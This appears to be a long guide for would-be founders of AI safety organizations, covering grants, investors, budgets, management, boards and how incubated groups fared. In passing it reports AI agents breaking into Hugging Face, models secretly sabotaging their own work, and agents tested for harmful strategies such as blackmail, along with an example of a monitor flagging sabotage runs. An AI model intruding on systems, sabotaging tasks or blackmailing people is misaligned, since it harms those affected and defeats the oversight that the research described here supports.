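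The wait is a drawback. Applications for the first round closed on August 23, 2026, with recommendations due two months later and money within a month after that. Rounds come every three months. A reader calculated that applicants would wait two to five months, which is slow by startup standards. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed deadline and that later waits should average about two months, falling to two or three weeks if the platform moves to monthly rounds in early 2027. Some donors also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants, which the next round can pay back. Until those plans are working, a founder who applies in December 2026 could hear in late January or not until April.

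### Project Tailwind

Project Tailwind, the call for founders that Coefficient Giving opened in September 2026, offers money at three stages.

| Stage | Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch an organization and hire |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not fixed | Start with an exceptional team, or expand one with a strong record |

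The call lists initiatives that Coefficient Giving would like to see, but founders can propose others. The funder is looking for people who can solve a piece of a major problem, move quickly and build a strong team. It calls them "philanthropic founders", entrepreneurs who pursue a public good that markets won't supply. Besides its referral bounty and talent scouts, it holds pitch days with partner organizations. These measures suggest that it expects many of its best candidates to apply only if prompted.

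Founders applying to Coefficient Giving first submit a short expression of interest. Coefficient invites promising candidates to send a proposal with their track record, abilities and plans, though the strongest may skip the proposal. After a short pitch meeting, Coefficient aims to decide and pay quickly. Budgets can include competitive salaries, and Coefficient asks people who hesitate because of pay to get in touch anyway.

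It doesn't promise to answer everyone. It automatically removes submissions that aren't directly about catastrophic risks from AI or that its software flags as AI-written, and it may close the call if too many arrive. AI-detection software makes mistakes, so a founder who uses a chatbot to polish their English could be turned away without learning why. Lightcone Commons runs a similar check but shows its evaluators the score and lets them decide. Applicants to either should write the text themselves, even if it's a little clumsy.

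Silence from Tailwind may mean rejection, a software error or a long queue, so the friends shouldn't wait for a reply before trying other funders. They could apply to Tailwind, Lightcone Commons and a regrantor in the same week, and tell each funder about the other applications. If they hear nothing from Tailwind after six weeks, they can ask a mentor who knows the staff to forward their page.

### Who gets the money

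The largest recent grant to a new organization went to people with long track records. Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK AI Security Institute, founded Resolution to do mathematical and experimental research on whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. The group waited six weeks for an answer from Coefficient, its only funder for now.

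The same $160 million would pay for 320 teams at $500,000 each, which is roughly what the groups in Catalyze Impact's pilot incubator asked for. Whether that would be a better use of the money depends partly on how many good small teams exist and partly on how many grantmakers are available to identify them. Investigating 320 proposals takes far more staff time than investigating one. Resolution also argues that its work needs a critical mass of excellent researchers in constant contact and a lot of computing power, which small groups can't assemble separately.

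A single large grant puts a lot of money behind one leader's judgment, though. It may also draw senior people away from governments, universities and other safety groups, so part of Resolution's gain would be their loss. Coefficient can withhold the last $52 million if hiring goes badly, which limits the risk of relying on one leader but not the loss to other organizations.

Small first grants sometimes do very well. Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project by Stanford students in 2019, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has recalled. The project became MATS, which started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Hazell cites this as evidence that speculative grants work. But this is one famous success that a funder chose to describe, and we would need a list of all the small grants from the same year to know how often they succeed.

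First-time founders also complain that they can't tell what funders want. The director of one advocacy group argued in 2025 that the main AI safety funders judged most policy proposals informally, while conventional foundations publish scoring rubrics and tell applicants how they scored. The director had hired staff and planned work without knowing how many meetings, press mentions or edited bills the donors expected for their money. Written criteria would make decisions easier to challenge and reduce the advantage of people who know the grantmakers. But a rubric rewards results that are easy to count, and the most valuable research often produces no such results in its first year.

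Before signing, founders can ask which result would make the funder renew the grant, and write the answer into the agreement. An answer such as "Two outside teams have run the tests and one has changed its monitoring system" is specific enough. If the grant officer can't name a result, the founders should expect renewal to depend on opinion.

For founders without a track record, the most realistic route is a series of small steps. A regrantor or small round pays for a few months of work, the results support a pre-seed application, and successful tests with users support a request for seed funding. Some founders can shorten this by recruiting an experienced partner. Others join an incubator with its own donors, such as Catalyze Impact, whose seed network aims to give early nonprofits around $50,000 to $300,000.

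### What investors fund

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and hope that a few become very valuable. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, now runs the Safe AI Fund, which backs companies working on AI safety. Ralston describes some of these companies in *How profits can drive AI safety*. Lucid Computing uses cryptography to prove where in the world an AI model is running, which could help enforce rules about who may use advanced chips. The AI Underwriting Company writes standards that let insurers cover AI agents. Chimera Cybersecurity protects small businesses from attacks. The fund has also invested in work on biological threats, identity checks, fact verification and data center security.

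Ralston argues that safety creates trust and trust creates markets. Billions of people board airplanes without worrying because aviation spent decades becoming safe, and cybersecurity has grown into a $300 billion industry without slowing the internet down. Ralston thinks philanthropy and regulation alone won't be enough.

Critics of this route complain that investors push safety companies toward ordinary security products. Investors have a financial reason to do so. Suppose that an investor puts in $500,000 and owns 8% after the next round, as in the earlier example of a SAFE. To get ten times the money back, the investor needs the company to be worth $62.5 million. Suppose also that five frontier labs each pay $200,000 a year for the sabotage tests. The company then earns $1 million a year, and even if it is valued at ten times its revenue, it is worth only $10 million. The investor has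 good reason to suggest selling something to the thousands of businesses that use AI coding tools, and most of them worry more about hackers than about a model that secretly sabotages its own work.

The complaint is partly true of Ralston's portfolio. Protecting small businesses is useful but has little to do with losing control of advanced AI. Verifying where a model runs is more relevant, because governments might one day need it to enforce an agreement. Ralston acknowledges that profit alone is unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems and permanent surveillance states, and that these need public money and international cooperation.

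Some safety work also serves paying customers. A lab has to stop thieves from stealing a dangerous model, and a company may pay for software that catches its AI agents misbehaving. In such cases, customers pay for at least some of the safety out of self-interest. They have less reason to pay when the harm would fall on others, such as future generations, so grants have to fund work that benefits only the public.

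The friends could ask a potential investor what they want the company to look like in five years. If the answer doesn't include sabotage tests, the friends should take a grant or find a different investor.

### Depending on AI companies' wealth

Much of the philanthropic money comes from the industry these organizations are trying to make safer. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to KQED, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Chen suspected that donors including Moskovitz and Tallinn held much of their wealth in AI. Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons together account for nearly three quarters of the money expected in 2026.

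Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will probably deepen this dependence. At the offering price, the shares that the co-founders have pledged to give away were worth $112 billion, more than 60 times what the field's funders expect to spend this year. The company also matches share donations by its employees, who number about 5,300, with shares of its own. But most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and many will give to global health or animal welfare. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told reporters that few technology executives have actually given away their fortunes.

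A founder should therefore not count on money from Anthropic donors in a 2027 budget. Berger said in July that Coefficient might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role, so more money may also mean more funders to approach.

The first danger is a fall in share prices. If a foundation keeps half of its assets in AI companies and those shares lose 80% of their value, it loses 40% of its total assets. It could maintain its grants for a while by spending faster, or it might cut new grants to protect the groups it already supports, which would hurt new organizations most. One person who commented on Chen's questions thought this might matter less than it seems, because slower AI progress would also make safety funding less urgent. That may be true overall, but a team with four months of funding left could still run out of money.

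The second danger is to independence. Stan gives the example of Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies now rises and falls with their value. An evaluator that finds a serious flaw in Anthropic's models could lower the value of the shares that fund its own salaries.

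No published evidence shows that any funder has pressed a grantee to soften a finding, and a donor who transfers shares to a nonprofit gives up the personal gain. Grantees may still soften findings without being asked, since people hesitate to annoy those who pay them. An organization that judges AI companies in public can protect itself by insisting on the right to publish without the funder's approval, disclosing who pays, and taking cash early instead of shares it has to hold. Taking the money early conflicts with the earlier advice to receive it in installments when a fiscal sponsor holds it, but the friends can ask the funder to set aside the whole sum in cash at the start and release it quarterly.

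### A budget for three people

Suppose the tests succeed and two outside teams have run them by the end of June 2027. The friends want to hire an engineer and work full-time from July 1 as a sponsored project. The sums below are invented but plausible for a team in an expensive US city.

| Item | 12 months |
|---|---|
| Three salaries of $120,000 | $360,000 |
| Payroll taxes and health insurance, at 25% | $90,000 |
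| Computing power and access to AI models | $60,000 |
| Desks, at $500 a person each month | $18,000 |
| Equipment, software and travel | $22,000 |
| Subtotal | $550,000 |
| Reserve for surprises, at 10% | $55,000 |
| Sponsor's fee, at 7% of spending | $42,000 |
| Total | $647,000 |

If nothing goes wrong, the team spends about $49,000 a month, including the sponsor's fee, and the unspent reserve extends the grant from 12 months to a little over 13. Salaries and related costs make up more than four fifths of the subtotal, so losing or postponing one hire changes the runway a lot, while cutting the travel budget barely affects it. If the friends raise only $400,000, they can fund three people for about eight months or the two founders alone for nearly a year.

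Tailwind's smallest pre-seed grant, $200,000, would last a team of three about four months. Founders should therefore ask for what their plan costs rather than choose the lowest figure to seem modest.

Donated computing power is the easiest saving. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service for safety research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If the team's tests suit such models, the credits would extend its runway by about a month. They would also add another AI company to its list of supporters.

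The renewal date matters as much as the total. If a decision takes six months and the money takes another month to arrive, the team has to apply at least seven months before its account is empty. A refusal after six months would leave only a month to find work for three people, so the table also shows a safer date three months earlier.

| | 12-month grant | 18-month grant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $647,000 | $971,000 |
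| Money runs out | June 30, 2028 | December 31, 2028 |
| Last date to apply for renewal | November 30, 2027 | May 31, 2028 |
| Safer date | August 31, 2027 | February 29, 2028 |

With a 12-month grant, the safer date to apply for more funding comes only two months after the team starts. The engineer may hardly have finished setting up, and the application would have to rest on work that the friends did before the grant. An 18-month grant costs 50% more but gives them eight months, four times as long, to produce something new. For a team that expects slow decisions, asking for 18 months is nearly always better, and the sum still fits within Tailwind's pre-seed range.

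Six months is a cautious assumption. If the funder has promised to answer renewal requests within six weeks, the last date for the 12-month grant moves from November to mid-April. The friends should get that promise by email before they rely on it.

The same delay applies to the first grant. A funder that needs seven months to decide and pay would have had to receive their application by December 1, 2026, before anybody had used their tests, for them to have money on July 1, 2027. They can ask a regrantor for $40,000 now to finish the tests and pay one founder through the spring. They can apply to Tailwind for the full budget as soon as the first outside team reports a result.

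## Managing a very small organization

If the grant arrives and the engineer starts on July 1, 2027, the two friends will have to manage someone, probably for the first time. Founders of a group of two to ten people usually fit management around their other work, with no experienced manager above them. Their board, if they have one, may rarely meet.

Lens Academy, which teaches people about the risks of superintelligent AI, had one full-time founder and several part-time contributors when it advertised for a co-founder. Larger groups can be nearly as stretched. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes a team of eight in London where Andrew Draganov is both research lead and program manager.

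Suppose each of the two friends works 45 hours a week. Together they might spend 12 hours on fundraising, 12 on hiring and outside meetings, 10 on accounts, contracts and reports, and 6 on supervising the engineer. That leaves 50 of their 90 hours for research, only slightly more than one full-time researcher would have.

Thin management can also hide failure. Brinkman and plex (2026) argue in *Two skillsets you need* that founders need entrepreneurial skills to make something people use, and impact skills to judge whether using it reduces the risk. They sum this up as impact = adoption × effectiveness. If four labs run the sabotage tests but the tests miss the most dangerous kinds of sabotage, adoption is high but effectiveness and impact are close to zero. Founders who only count users won't notice. Brinkman and plex drew on 30 conversations rather than data, and admit that they haven't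 mastered both sets of skills themselves.

### What founders can't put off

*What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one* lists four common mistakes: having no board or clear rules about who decides what, postponing legal basics, having no regular work routine, and hiring in the wrong order. Its writer spent 12 years setting up nonprofits in other fields and is new to AI safety, so the list is an informed guess about this field. The table adds supervision and research and describes the usual signs of neglect.

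| Task | What outsiders notice | What staff notice |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and pay | Former staff dispute what the organization owed them | Nobody is sure who owns the code or when someone's pay began |
| Supervision | Junior staff leave within months | A new hire loses weeks on a problem that an expert could solve in an hour |
| A research lead who can say no | The website lists more projects than people | Every project is nearly finished |
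| Checking results | Corrections follow publication | Only one person has ever run the code |
| A board with power over the founders | All the board members are the founders' friends | Nobody knows whom to call about a founder |
| A record of decisions | Two founders give a funder different accounts | The team has the same argument every month |

### Contracts and pay

Before the engineer starts, the friends should put the salary, hours, duties, notice period and ownership of the code in a written contract. Their sponsor will issue it, but only the friends can decide what the job is. Outside help with other legal and administrative work is worth having. In *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things*, the founder of Formation Research, which studies AI systems with hidden loyalties, recalled that such work took only about 5% of their time, with BlueDot and a specialist operations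 firm handling much of it.

A dispute at Nonlinear, a small group that incubated AI safety projects, shows how much trouble unclear terms can cause. For *Sharing information about Nonlinear*, Pace (2023) spent 100 to 200 hours investigating complaints from two former employees who had lived and traveled with the founders. Pace concluded that the two were not legally employed, that Nonlinear kept few accounts, and that it paid them $1,000 a month plus living costs. Both told Pace that they feared retaliation for speaking out. Pace warned readers that much of the material came from a search for negative information, and promised to pay each of the two $5,000 after publication.

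Nonlinear rejected most of this. It said that Chloe had a written contract, that it paid on time, and that it did all the accounting it knew was legally required. It denied retaliating and complained that Pace had refused to look at its evidence before publishing. It valued the pay package at about $70,000 a year, including about $58,000 in travel, housing and other expenses, and said that Alice later chose her own pay.

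Both sides agree that founders and staff shared a home, though outsiders can't settle every disagreement between them. By Nonlinear's own figures, more than four fifths of the pay package was covered expenses instead of cash. An employee who quits under such terms can lose housing and income on the same day. The two sides also disagreed about whether Alice's pay began in February or April, which a payslip would have settled. Nonlinear said it would no longer live with employees or use that pay structure, and that all its staff would work remotely.

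Founders also need a rule about who can move money. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), a co-founder of Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent global ban on superintelligent AI, disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader during an internal dispute. In a public statement included in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI said the assault happened because the victim refused to hand over access to funds, and stressed the group's commitment to nonviolence. Requiring approval for large payments from someone outside the team, such as the sponsor, can't prevent violence, but it means a single colleague doesn't have to be the one who refuses.

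### Supervising junior staff

Training programs give a rough idea of how much supervision beginners need. Robertson explains that at LASR Labs, a 12-week program in London, four participants write a paper with an experienced researcher while other staff manage the program.

The friends have no such supervisor, but a routine can make up for some of that. One of them should meet the engineer every week to agree on a written goal and give feedback on the previous one. An experienced researcher outside the team could read the engineer's plans every two weeks.

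Evidence from young companies suggests that regularly setting goals, measuring performance and giving feedback matters. *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?* (Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the founders of 100 Indian technology startups, whose median size was nine people. The researchers asked each founder how often they did these things, then paired the founders at random at a retreat in 2016. Each pair spent about two days advising each other on managing people and growing. Two years later, the companies of founders whose partner did these things roughly weekly instead of monthly had 28% more employees and were 10 percentage points more likely to be still operating (about 85% compared with 75%).

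Because the experiment paired founders at random, the founders' own ability is unlikely to explain the difference. But it tested advice from active managers, not weekly meetings themselves, and staff growth is a poor measure of a nonprofit's success. Founders who had an MBA or had been through an incubator hardly responded to the advice, so AI safety founders who have been through an incubator may gain less from it. The effect was stronger when the partners lived in the same city.

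Advice could also do harm, since founders with passive partners were more likely to fail. Before choosing an adviser, the friends should ask how often that person meets with their own staff.

Careful hiring reduces the need for supervision. Draganov and Robertson's team paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, then graded the proposals without seeing the applicants' names. Draganov thought the test and references would have been enough to judge research ability, and that the interviews mainly showed whether people would fit in. The test cost about $10,000, but a very small organization could give it to only ten finalists for about $2,000.

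### A research lead who can say no

A very small organization can finish only a few projects. One new research group wrote in *How we spent our first two weeks* that it had probably kept too many project ideas open for too long and run too few experiments to choose among them quickly. It also thought it was risky to start work before choosing well, and was unsure how to balance the two risks.

The friends should decide who leads the research before the engineer arrives. The lead could limit them to two projects at a time. The other founder can argue, but the lead makes the final decision. Co-founders who think of themselves as equals may dislike this, but without a lead they will tend to settle disagreements by doing what each of them wants, and the engineer will get two sets of instructions.

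Brinkman and plex describe a team that launches a tool, has 12 users six months later, and keeps adding features. A lead in that position should ask the 12 users what they do with the tool, and stop the project if they do little with it.

### Checking results before publication

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many young AI safety researchers publish their work online instead of in academic journals and conferences, partly because they expect very capable AI soon and think writing papers takes too long. Work published this way doesn't get outside review before publication, so a small team has to arrange its own review.

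The friends could start by having an engineer who didn't write the code run it from a clean copy and read the records of each run. Suppose their monitor flagged 60 of 100 runs, so the draft gives a detection rate of 60%. The engineer reads the records and finds that in 20 runs the model never tried to sabotage anything, and the monitor rightly flagged none of them. The correct rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, which nobody would find by rereading the draft.

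An outside researcher who is motivated to find mistakes should then have two weeks with the draft. If the results concern a lab's model, the lab can correct factual errors but shouldn't be able to veto publication. All this might delay publication by three weeks, which is worthwhile when a lab may change its monitoring because of the result.

### A board with power over the founders

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, observed in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* that nonprofit boards combine great power with unclear responsibility and almost no accountability. *How to structure a non-profit board* summarizes his view that a board's main job is to keep the chief executive in check and make sure major decisions are made carefully. Choosing members for their reputation, expertise or fundraising contacts distracts from this.

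In practice, the person a board is supposed to check often chooses its members. A commenter on *Nonprofit boards are weird* objected that donors have no say in the choice, but added that large funders have enormous power over small organizations and often investigate them thoroughly. Dash (2024), drawing on experience on boards, wrote in *Systems* that members who firmly disagree with the founder about the organization's purpose almost always end up leaving quietly.

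A founder can end up with nearly complete control without seeking it. In *Who sets my org's agenda*, a founder describes coming up with most of the ideas and choosing among them, while funders set limits indirectly and the board commented mostly afterwards. The founder calls this "control by default".

A board can check the founders only if its outside members can outvote them. If both founders sit on the board, it needs at least three outside members, because two could only tie the vote. Neither founder should vote on their own salary or dismissal. Dash (2024) recommends that boards regularly meet without the chief executive. The engineer should have an outside member's phone number, because nobody else in the organization could help in a dispute with both founders.

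Meeting with trustees for an hour four times a year takes very little time, even for a three-person organization. Formation Research's founder began informally, by asking people they trusted to meet every quarter, read an occasional document and answer questions online. Some later agreed to become legal trustees or advisers. Informal trustees give good advice but can't dismiss anyone.

While the friends' project belongs to a sponsor, the sponsor's board holds the legal power, and that board may be responsible for dozens of other projects. The friends could ask the sponsor to agree in writing that their advisers can bring complaints about either founder directly to the sponsor.

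### A record of decisions

The friends should keep one shared document that records the date of each important decision, who made it, why, and what would change their minds. Dash recommends recording major spending, changes of strategy and key hires in board minutes. Updating the document takes a few minutes a week and helps with grant reports. It also protects both friends if one of them leaves.

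Part of the Nonlinear dispute concerned a fund of about $240,000. Alice had expected the project to give her financial independence. Nonlinear replied that she was managing one of its projects, that several written records showed this, and that it had never sent her a grant agreement. An agreement signed by both sides on the day Alice took over the project would have taken an hour and probably prevented this part of the dispute.

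### What a small team can buy or share

| Help | What it does for founders | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal sponsor | Payroll, accounts, tax returns | Usually doesn't judge research or supervise daily work |
| Operations firm | Bookkeeping, hiring rounds, legal setup | Costs money, and can't overrule the founders who hired it |
| Part-time adviser | Criticism of plans, drafts and management | Has a few hours a month and no authority |
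| Shared office | Daily conversations with other researchers | Costs rent, often in an expensive city |
| AI agents | Code, bookkeeping, routine paperwork | Someone has to check the work and answer for it |

Impact Ops helped Formation Research with contracts and with leaving its sponsor. *Lessons learned from two years* describes how the firm grew from three people to 11 after its founding in April 2023 and supported more than 50 organizations, about half of them no more than three years old. It handles finance, hiring, legal setup, donor checks, operational reviews, and computer systems. For the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, it built a dashboard that shows each fund's runway almost in real time. Musyimi reported in 2026 that Impact Ops was supporting about 40 organizations.

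Impact Ops earned more than $1 million from clients in its first two years, an average of about $20,000 each. It depends on these fees, so it can't do much for founders who are still waiting for their first grant. Free help often has conditions. Stanford GSB's *Client Eligibility Criteria* for volunteer consulting by business school alumni include charity status, a full-time paid director and a budget of at least $250,000. The friends' budget of $647,000 is large enough, but a project inside a sponsor has no charity status of its own.

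An experiment in Nigeria suggests that founders are better off buying finance and marketing skills than learning them. Anderson and McKenzie (2022), in *Improving business practices and the boundary of the entrepreneur*, randomly assigned small firms to receive training, consulting, a worker with these skills, or an outside professional to do the tasks. Hiring and outsourcing both worked better than training, and they did at least as well as consulting at half the cost. Firms that hired or outsourced also had faster growth in sales and profits over two years.

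AI safety nonprofits rarely sell anything, so the marketing results may not apply to them. The finance results probably do, because a charity's bookkeeping resembles a shop's. Founders may still not buy professional help. According to ANDE, a network of organizations that support small businesses, better information alone was not enough to make firms use professional services.

AI agents can now do some of this work. Impact Ops reports notable success with AI tools in accounting. Draganov and Robertson tested applicants with a written proposal because it resembled how researchers work now that they have AI coding agents. Checking the agents' work then becomes the bottleneck. If an agent writes ten sabotage tests a day and a founder needs 45 minutes to review each one, the reviews take seven and a half hours, which leaves the founder little time to decide which tests are worth writing. An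 agent also can't take legal responsibility for a tax return or make a founder stop.

Hiring an operations manager solves more of these problems but costs more. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one* argues that this is often the best early hire for a founder who does research. At the friends' pay rates, a full-time manager would cost $150,000 a year, including taxes and insurance, and take over perhaps ten hours of work a week. The hire makes more financial sense in a larger group. About four months after it started, Draganov and Robertson's team of eight was advertising for a program manager and someone to handle communications and operations.

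Kairos and Constellation call the lack of capable managers, operators and leaders one of the field's largest talent gaps, and blame career paths that push ambitious newcomers toward research fellowships. They had reason to stress the shortage because they were announcing a residency for such people, but Zurek found something similar in interviews with employers.

For three people, a sponsor and a good adviser are probably enough. Paying an experienced researcher $200 an hour to read plans and drafts for eight hours a month would cost $19,200 a year, about a third of the reserve in the friends' budget.

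## How long new organizations last and how they end

The two friends could pick a good sponsor, hire a good engineer and still have to close their organization in 2028. Nobody appears to have published a survival rate for AI safety organizations, and any figure would depend heavily on what counts as surviving.

### What counts as surviving

Suppose the friends turn their project into a company and stop work in June 2028. They keep the company registered because that costs little, and the engineer takes the tests to a job at a larger evaluation group. A business register would still list the company as active, its funders would say it had closed, and the engineer might say the work was going better than before.

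A workable rule is that an organization survives as long as somebody regularly works on its stated purpose and its own leaders decide what that work is. A renamed organization has therefore survived. A dormant legal shell has not, because nobody works there. A team that joins a larger group has not survived either, because somebody else now makes the decisions, even if the team does better work as a result. Working groups are harder to classify. Six unpaid people who meet every month around a shared idea have survived if they still produce something, even though the group doesn't provide a founder with a salary.

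### Eleven organizations, almost two years later

Survival estimates can easily be too high if they count only organizations that are still visible. The pilot incubator in London avoids this problem because Catalyze Impact listed all eleven of its organizations in early 2025, before anyone knew how they would do.

Four of them were still working in 2026, or probably were. Wiser Human has stayed closest to its plan. Its first project borrowed methods that companies use against disloyal staff and tested whether they could steer AI agents away from harmful strategies such as blackmail. Wiser Human spent all the money for this on computing, mainly for 60,000 tests, published a paper and said it would continue. Wiser Human's *Expression of Interest*, a form from late 2025, describes the next step, which is to build safeguards for agents that run on frontier models. One founder, Francesca Gomez,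 also led a research team in another organization's program in early 2026. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues published its results in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*

Live Theory belongs to a community that has changed its name several times and is now called Groundless. The community seems to be more of a working group than an employer. It lists workshops, talks and a 2025 project in which about 20 people built eight prototypes of new ways to work with AI.

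Netholabs still operates but may have left the field, since reducing serious risks no longer seems to be its main purpose. In early 2025 it aimed to build faithful models of brains in order to preserve human agency. By August 2026 it described itself as a lab "building general intelligence at biological efficiency" and promised more efficient AI and more capable robots. Luthien's founder has left, and its software now belongs to a company under new leadership.

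Four others have ended or probably have. Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed project and Lyra Research merged into Coordinal Research, which is now dormant. Thibodeau mentions a startup in an undated profile, but he left Coordinal in October 2025. The spring 2026 project list of SPAR, a part-time research program, lists Anchor Research's founder, Diogo Cruz, as independent, so Anchor has probably stopped operating.

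AI Leadership Collective planned to train employees of frontier labs. Within months, its co-founder Cecilia Callas told Catalyze Impact that the team had seed funding for a communications project instead. According to *Cecilia Callas*, Esalen's speaker page for an October 2026 workshop, Callas now works at Anthropic, explaining the importance of AI safety.

It is unclear whether the last three, TamperSec, More Light and Aintelope, are still operating. Jonathan H, the founder of TamperSec, was recruiting engineers until March 16, 2025.

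| Organization in early 2025 | What happened next | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Finished its first project and planned more | Probably active |
| Live Theory | Took the name Groundless | Active as a community |
| Netholabs | Turned to building general intelligence | Active, with a different purpose |
| Luthien | Passed its software to a company; founder left | Active under new leadership |
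| Thibodeau's project | Merged into Coordinal | Ended |
| Lyra Research | Merged into Coordinal | Ended |
| Anchor Research | Founder works independently | Probably ended |
| AI Leadership Collective | Changed its plan; a co-founder joined Anthropic | Probably ended |
| TamperSec | Was hiring in March 2025 | Unclear |
| More Light | No clear sign either way | Unclear |
| Aintelope | No clear sign either way | Unclear |

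Between four and seven of the eleven, or 36% to 64%, have therefore survived. If survival also requires keeping the original purpose and founder, Netholabs and Luthien are excluded and the count is two to five.

A cohort of eleven is too small to show whether incubated organizations usually fail or usually last. If four survived, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying survival rate runs from about 11% to 69%. If seven survived, it runs from about 31% to 89%.

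Early fundraising was a poor predictor of outcomes. Of the three organizations that Catalyze's results report highlighted as promising, only Wiser Human is still following its plan under its founders, and it had raised far less than Luthien or Coordinal.

### How other new organizations fare

About 80% of new private US workplaces with employees are still open after one year, about 70% after two and about half after five, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the UK, Office for National Statistics data show that about 40% of newly registered businesses last five years.

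If the Catalyze organizations had the same odds as new American workplaces, about eight of the eleven would still be operating after two years. Seven survivors would be an ordinary result, but four or fewer would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so whether the cohort did normally or badly depends on the three organizations whose status is unclear. A funder thinking of backing an incubator could ask their founders.

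The comparison is a little unfair to Catalyze because the American figures include a workplace only once it employs somebody, while some of the eleven were one person with a plan. The figures also include new branches of established companies, which have a parent company to fund them.

Charities seem to close less often than companies. Harrison and Laincz (2008), in *Entry and Exit in the Nonprofit Sector*, found lower exit rates among US nonprofits than among for-profit firms. But closures can take years to show up in official records. The IRS automatically revokes a charity's tax-exempt status only after it has missed three annual filings in a row, so a charity that stopped work in its first year can appear active for several more.

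Charity Entrepreneurship is a closer match because it also selects founders and starts organizations from scratch. It has said that about one in five of its charities shut down within their first two years. It also says it has incubated more than 50 charities since 2018, which have raised more than $68 million. That is about 19 times the $3.6 million it gave them in seed grants, although a few large charities may account for much of the total.

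Founders in Charity Entrepreneurship's program have two advantages that the Catalyze founders lacked. Its staff research and recommend ideas before each program begins, and the resulting charities can approach several large funders with different interests, including GiveWell, Founders Pledge and Animal Charity Evaluators. An AI safety incubator therefore probably couldn't do much better than a closure rate of one in five.

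None of these figures measures whether the organizations did any good. Hobbhahn was willing to see more than half of new AI safety organizations fail, and an incubator that never closes any of its organizations may be slow to admit mistakes.

### Founders who had no job

Official survival rates cover both founders who left a good job and founders who couldn't find one. Economists have tried to separate the two groups, with more encouraging results than one might expect.

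*Forced Entrepreneurs* (Hacamo and Kleiner, 2022) uses the employment histories of 640,000 US workers to compare people who finished college when unemployment was high with people who finished in better years. Hardly anyone chooses the state of the economy when they graduate, so this is a fairly good test of the effect of being pushed into founding. Graduates of bad years were more likely to start firms, and their firms were more likely to survive, innovate and attract venture capital than those of people who founded by choice. Hacamo and Kleiner attribute this to hard times pushing some people into founding who would otherwise have earned high salaries as employees.

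Evidence from Germany is more mixed. Caliendo, Hogenacker and colleagues (2015) surveyed ordinary founders and formerly unemployed founders who had received a state subsidy. *Subsidized start-ups out of unemployment* reports that 19 months after starting, the subsidized firms were more likely to have survived but had lower incomes, grew less and innovated less. A firm can last because it does well or because its owner has no other job options. The subsidy also helped these firms through their early months.

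In 2002 France began to let unemployed people who started a firm keep their right to benefits if it failed. Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020) studied the reform in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* and found that more people started firms. The new firms began smaller but survived and grew about as well as earlier ones, so insuring people against failure didn't noticeably lower the quality of the founders.

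Training alone seems to do much less. *Behind the GATE Experiment* (Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) covers a US program that randomly offered free entrepreneurship training to some of more than 4,000 applicants. The offer made people who were unemployed at the start more likely to own a business for a while, but the effect had faded by the five-year survey. The researchers found no gains in sales, earnings or employees.

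The American graduates are probably the best comparison for rejected MATS applicants. Both groups are educated people who faced a shortage of openings, and rejection is weaker evidence about their ability than it would be in a field with plenty of jobs. But the graduates' firms had to please customers and investors, whereas most AI safety organizations have to please a few grantmakers. Many people who can't find a safety job can also find a well-paid technical one, so they aren't unemployed in the German study's sense.

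The French result is the most useful for funders. Offering founders a salary, or a few months of guaranteed pay if the organization closes, may attract more people without attracting worse ones. GovAI's program gives its founders similar security.

### Coordinal Research

In May 2026, Ronak Mehta announced that Coordinal Research was winding down. It had aimed to build a platform that automates safety research. A researcher would type a request, such as repeating a published experiment with one change, and AI agents would write the code, run the experiment, and return a report with a record of what they had done. Mehta expected AI to speed up all research and wanted safety research to benefit early.

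Mehta finished MATS in autumn 2024, left a machine learning job and joined the Catalyze pilot. The application included a rough scoring of possible projects, in which automated research rated as important and neglected. Mehta and a first partner from the program stopped working together at the end of January 2025, and Mehta then partnered with Thibodeau.

The two spent much of the next six months applying to four funders, which turned them down or didn't answer in time to help. They had no income from the project and paid for computing themselves. In April an investor who had rejected both their pitches at Catalyze reconsidered after an introduction from someone in their shared office and an email that took Mehta three hours to write. Coordinal received $125,000 through a SAFE with a "most favored nation" clause, which lets the investor switch to any better terms a later investor gets. The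 founders had argued for weeks about whether to be a charity or a company, until Mehta tired of the question and registered a company in a day.

They then divided their attention among running workshops for MATS, building two prototypes in parallel, taking part in the 5050 program and starting a new product to oversee AI agents. They separated in October and had to undo their equal split of the company. Mehta started again with another co-founder in November, opened talks with Coefficient Giving in December, and ended the partnership with the new co-founder in late January 2026.

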